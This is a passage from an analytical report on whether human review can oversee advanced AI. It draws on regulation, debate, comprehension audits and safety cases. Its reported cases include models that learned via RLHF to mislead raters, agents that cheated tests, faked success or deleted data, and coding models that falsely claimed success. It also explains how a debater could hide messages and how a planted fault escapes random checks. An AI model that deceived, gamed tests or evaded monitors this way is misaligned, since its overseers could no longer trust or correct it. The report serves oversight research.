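Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum caseload or a detection rate that overseers must reach. Regulators may also struggle to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address that requirement. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether the overseer would press it when needed would require something like seeded errors, which neither article mandates.

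Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would accept 30% of false matches, and they judge independently, both would accept only 9%. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Police and border guards are likely to be among the main users of these systems.

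None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the rules for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles, so there is no record yet of whether they improve review.

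The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't include using AI to build other AI systems, so Article 14 wouldn't by itself require anyone at a laboratory to oversee an AI that writes the code for its successor.

### Approval before an AI improves itself

In March 2024, AI researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allows an AI to copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it would apply to a company whose current model builds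 the next one.

The signatories didn't define approval, so a company could have a person approve every change to its code, or only the decision to train the new model. A person already approves the outputs of the research tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic, and that might satisfy the wording.

If she approves only the training run, she depends on everyone who reviewed the work that went into it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI writes 5,000 changes for a new model, one in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws. The chance that at least one flaw gets through is

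$$1-(1-0.001 \times 0.4)^{5000} \approx 86\%$$

Her approval would be explicit, but it wouldn't be much evidence that the code was sound.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and argue that laboratories can't honour the red line unless their staff understand what they approve. This goes slightly too far, because a manager who can't follow the code can still refuse to start a training run if the safety tests aren't finished. She can notice that evidence is missing, though she probably couldn't tell if the evidence she had were false.

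The signatories also addressed the possibility that an AI might mislead the person who approves it. Under another red line, no system should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. The signatories want developers to demonstrate that their systems will stay within the red lines, such as through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. Human approval is therefore only part of their proposal, and the approver would have this evidence as well as her own reading of the AI's work.

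### Training on human ratings

People's approval can also shape how an AI behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an AI trains on scores from a model that predicts people's ratings, as in the proposal by Leike and colleagues. If people approve wrong answers that look right, training may reward the AI for producing more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge an AI-written program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

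| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Rise in share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The AI's accuracy barely improved. On questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have detected about 50% of these errors.

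After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Its faulty programs could also pass all the tests that an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with planted flaws. It did no better than chance on these models, which is another sign that success with planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

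The evaluators had little chance to be thorough. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The programming result also depends on a weak training signal. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of AI agents that left work incomplete or faked tests, so systems still sometimes learn to appear successful instead of doing the task. But those reports don't show how often people approved the result.

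Training AI on human ratings requires people to recognise a good answer when they see one, an assumption Leike and colleagues stated explicitly in 2018. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that people can get worse at this as the AI learns what they approve. A reviewer's detection rate before the AI is trained may therefore poorly predict her rate afterwards.

### Critique and debate

Researchers hope to support the human judge with other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. In the simplest version, an AI criticises a piece of work and a person decides whether the criticism is right, much as experts confirmed the mistakes that OSVerify found. In a debate, the AI that did the work can answer its critic.

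Suppose an AI claims that a brief with 60 citations is sound. Its opponent attacks the weakest one, arguing that the cited case doesn't support the point. The first AI replies, the opponent points to a particular paragraph, and the judge has to read only that paragraph. She doesn't need to check the other 59 citations if she can assume that the opponent would have attacked a worse one.

Debate could be especially useful for catching omissions, because an opponent who has found a missing case can point it out to a reviewer who would otherwise have to search for it. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to make the general point. A judge who sees only a proposed solution can handle problems in NP, but if two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP and also claims such as "this Sudoku has no solution".

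Real debaters don't play perfectly. A dishonest one might make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the false step, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) cites a newer form of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that addresses this. In theory, an honest debater can win it with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, though the proof needs an assumption about how stable the arguments are.

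Debate also fails if the opponent has the same blind spot as the AI it is criticising. In legal work, opposing lawyers found the fake case that partners at a large Illinois firm had missed, but Hannah Payne's lawyer apparently didn't notice the fake citations in her Georgia case.

Experiments in which people judge debates have given mixed but fairly encouraging results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that a single exchange of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions under time pressure. A year later, Michael and colleagues had people debate over several rounds about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a similar experiment with AI debaters in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared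 with 60% when they heard no arguments.

In the last two experiments, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could check part of each argument. The judges were weaker than the debaters only because the researchers had hidden the story from them, and most judges could have answered the questions by reading it. It is less clear that debate would help a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory has used such methods in production.

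Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, a debate can influence her in other ways. In Holland and colleagues' example, an AI has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It argues honestly, but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which isn't part of the question. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but she may also blame the maintenance crew.

The proof uses a formal debate with T steps. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and its opponent can challenge a report that is too far off. The debater can shift every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden message. If Δ is small enough, this hardly affects its chance of winning. The information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the debater has conveyed the whole message. A debater that halves Δ therefore needs about four times as many steps to convey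 the same amount of information.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy that lets the opponent challenge a consistent lean over many steps. The smallest lean this can expose shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so checking 100 steps can expose a lean about a tenth as large as checking one step can. But the judge has more to check, and the remedy is designed for this particular kind of shading.

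The result is about the information in a transcript, and the study did not test whether a human judge would notice the hint or act on it. But Holland and colleagues cite separate work from 2026 in which language models manipulated beliefs with evidence that contained no directly false claims. A laboratory that used debate to approve an AI's work would have reason to examine what its judges came to believe, as well as whether their verdicts were right.

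### Oral examinations for the people who approve

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test the reviewers themselves. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the paper, also took part in the Beijing dialogue, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and at short notice question the people responsible for it. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. No one person would have to know everything, as long as each important part had someone who could explain it.

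If the team failed, the laboratory would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it would also have to withdraw systems it had already released. A team that didn't attend the meeting in time would face the same restrictions as one that failed, until the meeting took place.

Auditors couldn't examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this takes:

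| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 5% of the work would fail an audit, it would take 45 audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Those audits would require up to 68 hours of meetings, plus preparation, which seems manageable for a large laboratory. If only 1% of the work would fail, the same chance would require 230 audits.

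These numbers hold only if auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognised it only 70% of the time, a laboratory would need 65 audits instead of 45. This many audits would also miss most failures. If 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 45 random audits would find two or three of them. The audits are therefore best suited to discovering that understanding has declined across an organisation, which is the purpose Bodkin and colleagues give them.

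An audit also wouldn't show that the people who passed had caught the AI's mistakes. The radiologists in the study by Taib and colleagues understood mammograms well but overlooked most of the cancers the AI had missed. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect researchers to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can do that well yet. A team could pass by explaining its code and experiments and still not know whether the resulting model was safe.

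No laboratory has tried the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

### Could requiring sign-off make things worse?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms fail to help and also do harm. In his view, people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and the promise of it makes it easier for an agency to justify using a flawed algorithm and to avoid asking whether it should use one at all. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works.

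This applies beyond European law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which draws on Green's work, lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in automated decisions.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A doctor whose employer gives her a few seconds per claim could be in this position, but a lawyer who had days to look up her citations isn't, because she could easily have prevented the error.

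Bodkin and colleagues try to keep their audits from producing scapegoats by holding the whole team responsible and barring the laboratory from punishing individuals who fail. That may encourage honest answers, but it leaves most of the pressure on managers, who would have to accept the delay.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that a responsible person is useful even if she catches few errors, because the people affected have someone to challenge. The patients suing Cigna could argue that it broke its promise that a medical director would decide. They would have had a weaker case if their plans had promised only that software would compare two codes. Responsibility can also give an organisation a reason to improve. The Illinois law firm, for example, had to pay a larger fine than the partner who used ChatGPT. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who conclude that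 a morally responsible overseer with the right intentions is generally suited to reducing the risks of high-risk AI.

This is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for decisions that people can appeal, such as insurance refusals, but a much weaker reason to rely on that person to prevent harm that no appeal could undo. It also doesn't address Green's complaint that having a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable.

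One way to address that complaint is to judge the system's risk before counting the reviewer as a safeguard. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI agents in drug development. A company would first rate an agent on how independently it acts, whether its actions can be reversed, how easily people can trace them and how they could affect patients. The rating would include actions the agent could take if its controls failed. The company would then have to validate human review as part of the workflow, like any other control, and couldn't lower the initial rating just by adding a reviewer's signature.

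### What each proposal needs from the reviewer

| Proposal | What it assumes about the reviewer | Professional finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | She can resist automation bias once she knows about it, and will use her power to override | Wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, and Polish clerks changed 0.58% of profiles |
| Explicit approval before an AI improves itself | She knows what she is approving and is free to refuse | A Georgia judge signed an order with at least nine faulty citations that a prosecutor had drafted with AI |
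| Training on human ratings | She can tell a correct answer from a convincing one | Most physicians called AI-drafted messages trustworthy, but on average they missed two-thirds of the planted errors |
| Critique and debate | She can settle a narrow dispute correctly, and the opposing AI will raise the errors that matter | Opposing lawyers have caught false citations that a firm's own reviewers missed, but not in every case |
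| Comprehension audits | If she understands the work, she will notice what is wrong with it | Experienced radiologists found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when reading alone, but 39% when using the AI |

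## Where does the comparison with advanced AI fail?

A radiologist who checks an AI's marks could have read the mammogram without them, and biopsies and later screenings usually show whether she was right. A person who approves the work of a more capable AI may be unable to do that work herself and may never learn whether her decision was right. But she may have months to make one decision, and her colleagues can first run the same AI on the same problem thousands of times. Evidence from professional review could therefore overstate how well people can oversee advanced AI in some ways and understate it in others.

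### A safety case that compared AI with employees

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind relied on a comparison with human workers in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside Google even if it had goals its developers never intended. Causing such harm would require some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. The company based the stealth requirement on the comparison with workers. It reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under the same oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy.

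*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind that claim and offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls let a single bad change through.

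The reviewers also say the analogy between AI systems and employees is weak. An AI can act faster and at greater scale than a person, and produce more output than people can realistically review. Its copies share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so they can all fail in the same way at once. Google DeepMind had listed several of these differences itself, but the reviewers say it didn't resolve them.

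Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe, which is a standard way to counter a developer's bias towards its own product. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as a research exercise. The gap they found in the safety case's argument doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

Google DeepMind reasoned that overseeing AI would work because overseeing people does. The pessimistic argument starts from failures in professional review and predicts more failures with advanced AI. Speed, scale and correlated failure weaken Google DeepMind's argument but mostly strengthen the pessimistic one.

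### What makes advanced AI harder to oversee

With advanced AI, the reviewer may be unable to do the task herself, which is probably the most important difference. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents research how to make their successors safe. An agent's argument might depend on concepts that people don't have, and then extra reviewing time wouldn't expose a mistake in it. Agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is for.

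How much this matters depends on the task. A mathematician can use Lean to check a proof that she couldn't have written, provided that somebody confirms the formal theorem matches the original. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is especially optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. But somebody still has to judge whether a model that behaves well in an experiment will behave well after release. A proof checker can't make that judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

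Professionals also discover some of their mistakes in time to do better. Science corrects itself too, though slowly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned it after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but people who wrongly conclude that a new AI is safe may discover their mistake only after releasing it.

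Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* gives a condition under which late correction is good enough. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions an AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The damage before retraining is then at most about

$$\rho \times k$$

If a shop's AI can lose at most $50 on a refund, and developers retrain it after every 2,000 refunds, it can lose at most $100,000 between retrainings. Retraining more often lowers that limit, but never below the most a single decision can lose, so it can't help when one action could be catastrophic. Christiano also says that small decisions can add up to serious trouble if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

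Using many copies of one AI changes the pattern of errors. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new law. About ten will misread it, and the others may notice. If 1,000 copies of one AI read it instead, there could be a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the copies can't correct one another.

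Different companies' models may not correct one another much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When n forecasters make equally large errors with correlation R, the variance of the error in their average forecast, as a share of one forecaster's, is

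$$\frac{1+(n-1)R}{n}$$

Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes 53% of the variance, but averaging the three models removes only 15%. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from earlier research and the models included GPT-4o, which is now old. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

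Correlated errors can also make a large amount of evidence misleading. Suppose ten AI-written papers each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will miss such shared assumptions. A reviewer who misses one could check every paper carefully and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

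### Random checks and a planted fault

Some errors pass review because training on human approval favours them, as in the experiments described earlier. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

A future system might go further and deliberately hide a harmful fault where reviewers are unlikely to look. Random checks, which work well against ordinary errors, give little protection against this. Suppose that an AI produces 10,000 items, and reviewers check 100 at random and recognise every fault they see. If each item has an independent 5% chance of a certain fault, the chance that they find at least one case is

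$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If the AI has planted one fault in one item, the chance that they find it is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%$$

Reviewers would have to check 9,000 items for a 90% chance of finding the planted fault. If they recognised only half of the faults they saw, their chance of finding the ordinary fault would still be about 92%, but their chance of finding the planted one would fall to 0.5%.

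Finding a single case of the common fault also helps far more than finding the planted one, because developers then know to look for the others. Finding the planted fault after release may be too late. Reviewers would do better to identify the places where a fault could do severe harm and check all of them. If only 200 of the 10,000 items could cause a disaster, reviewers can check all 200, but somebody has to identify them correctly first.

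None of the professional studies involved an AI that was trying to deceive its reviewer, so they can't show how well people would do against one. The safety case contains a little evidence on this. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's own tests showed that current models could sway people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Ordinary sampling remains useful if advanced systems don't try to deceive people, but if they do, this difference from the studies could matter more than all the others.

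### Long runs and actions nobody can undo

A doctor can correct an AI-drafted message before she sends it, but an AI agent carrying out a long task may already have done harm by the time anyone sees the result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. In some runs that counted as successful, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked its success. A reviewer who checked only the final result could approve all of these runs.

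*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents need human supervision while they work. It adds that testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions, because developers build agents to handle new situations.

Supervising each action can also fail. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these approvals with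 an automated check.

A person who reads the whole record of a run might catch mistakes that the agent misses. In 68 of the runs (72%) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the record contained evidence that the agent was mistaken before any visible symptom appeared. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs.

But people also miss errors in these records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with important effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks,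 and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

Long runs may be the difference for which the professional record is already the best guide, because the same pattern of quick approval has appeared in tests with agents. Irreversible harm is a separate problem, because catching half of the errors is useful when each one costs $50 but is poor protection against an error that a company can't survive. Organisations can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the data needed for recovery, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove its ability to do damage. Keeping backups that the agent can't change or delete makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible.

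### What makes it easier

Developers can test an AI in ways that nobody could test a trainee. They can give it the same task thousands of times, change one detail and see whether its answer changes. They can also tempt it to cheat and count how often it does. These tests make a fault shared by every copy easier to study, and developers can correct all the copies together.

Testing can show that failures are uncommon, but it usually can't show that they are rare enough to ignore. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to Barrett and colleagues, and no known method can demonstrate this by testing behaviour alone. By the earlier rule for samples with no errors, demonstrating it would take about three billion runs without a failure.

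The tests also have to cover the right situations. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests in Google DeepMind's safety case measured much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. An AI that recognises a test could also hide its abilities, in which case repeating the test would add little. Repeated testing is therefore a large advantage against common, accidental faults but a much smaller one against deliberate deception.

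Developers can also look inside the system. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because their intentions are often explicit in their written reasoning. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, which no insurer can do with a claims reviewer. But these signs are indirect evidence, and people have to judge what they mean for a new model. This access could become one of the most important advantages, but it seems unwise to count on it for now.

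People can also concentrate their effort. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that people have the final say on decisions, which are rare, and let software run the mechanical checks on the many individual changes. Anthropic's data fit this idea, since users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This doesn't prove that users review plans better, because plans may more often fail to suit their tastes.

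The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is an example of slow review. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work, on one round of comments on a single document. They found vague definitions, overlapping tests and a central premise with little support. Nobody knows what they missed, but they worked very differently from a doctor approving claims in a batch.

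Concentrating review on important decisions works only if people can tell which decisions are important. The CrowdStrike update changed a configuration file, so a system that reserved human review for major decisions might well have let it through. Input and output limits, gradual releases and quick ways to reverse a change would help with errors that nobody recognised as important.

A laboratory can also pay its reviewers for the errors they find or give them a fixed salary, so it needn't copy the incentives in claims work. This difference is the easiest to create, but competition may also make it the easiest to lose. Barrett and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour weaker oversight, and a laboratory that is losing to a competitor may give its reviewers a week when they need three months.

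Finally, AI can do some of the checking. In the study of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. (The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked.) For obvious dangers in a long series of actions, software is the better first check.

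AI checkers are less reassuring when they oversee a system stronger than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. At a fixed gap in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% in each of the other games. Success fell further as the overseen system got stronger. The games were simple and the models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they suggest that results depend heavily on how people set up the oversight.

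### Does failure on easier tasks predict failure on harder ones?

Whether the pessimistic argument holds depends on why the professionals missed the errors.

| Why reviewers may have missed errors | Professional example | What it predicts for slow review of a few decisions |
|---|---|---|
| They had too little time or the wrong incentives | Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per refusal, a figure Cigna disputes | Little, since a laboratory can change both |
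| Nobody had the job of making an easy check | Partners at an Illinois law firm reviewed a brief without looking up its cases | Little, if a named person or a program makes the check |
| They deferred to the AI or searched less carefully | Radiologists found 71% of the AI's missed cancers alone and 39% with its help | Similar failures, and perhaps worse ones as the AI improves |
| The draft left out something important | Most physicians missed signs of ketoacidosis that a drafted reply ignored | Worse failures, if reviewers don't know what should be there |

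Some evidence suggests that people defer more to AI as its quality improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Paying reviewers more or removing a quota wouldn't necessarily fix this.

How much extra time would help depends on why reviewers miss errors. Suppose reviewers miss 60 of 100 errors. If haste causes 45 of those misses, giving reviewers ample time could leave only 15. If haste causes only 15, the same change would leave 45. Most studies of professionals don't separate the causes, so the overall miss rate is a poor predictor of how many errors reviewers would miss at a laboratory that gives them plenty of time.

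A formal proof of a difficult theorem may be easier to verify than an ordinary mammogram. Failures of review in radiology therefore predict little about work that can be checked with a reliable test, but more about work where the reviewer must rely on her own judgement, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe.

The broader evidence on people working with AI gives some support to the pessimists. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI led to losses on tasks that involved making decisions, as approving AI output does, and to significantly greater gains on tasks that involved creating content. But results differed greatly between experiments. In their 2026 update, about 94% of the variation in how human-AI pairs compared with the better partner alone reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. An average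 across such different tasks is a weak basis for predicting results on a new task.

### Does success in screening carry over?

AI-supported screening did well in large trials even though radiologists often miss the AI's errors, but those results don't show that imperfect review is good enough for advanced AI in general. Screening programmes handle many similar cases, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. If the software gets worse, the people running the programme can change its settings or stop using it. One bad reading can be fatal, but it harms one patient, and staff can still correct the programme afterwards.

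This success should carry over to other work where people find errors in time to correct the system, such as handling refunds or sorting documents that lawyers will sample later. In Christiano's terms, the possible damage before correction is small compared with everything at stake. The success shouldn't carry over to a one-time decision to give a new AI control of important infrastructure, because there would be no earlier similar decisions to learn from and the first clear evidence of a mistake might be a disaster.

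Even a long record of success can't reveal whether an AI would behave differently once it had more power. A radiology program has no reason to perform well during a trial and badly afterwards, but a system that was trying to pass its tests would have one.

### How much weight should the record carry?

Supporters of the comparison can point out that errors got past trained people who could do the work themselves. This happened in several professions, with different incentives and kinds of AI, and the recent tests with coding agents found similar failures. Anyone who expects a new group of reviewers to do much better should have to show it by testing them with planted errors and independent checks. Barrett and colleagues' main complaint about oversight in the safety case was that the company assumed oversight would work.

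The record of professional review could be too pessimistic about human oversight of advanced AI. Most of it concerns people who read an AI's output quickly, often as one task among many. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model could spend several months on the decision and use thousands of tests, evidence from inside the model and outside reviewers. Human judgement would be the last part of that process and wouldn't have to catch every error by itself. The record could also be too optimistic, because none of the AIs in it tried to fool their reviewers, and the reviewers could understand almost all of the work.

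Both arguments are good, but they apply to different proposals. The record is strong evidence against a plan in which a person approves hundreds of an agent's actions and nothing else prevents harm. Opponents are right that it is much weaker evidence about a slow decision with extensive testing. Reviewers may still be ineffective in that case, because those who interpret the tests can defer to a convincing AI, as radiologists do.
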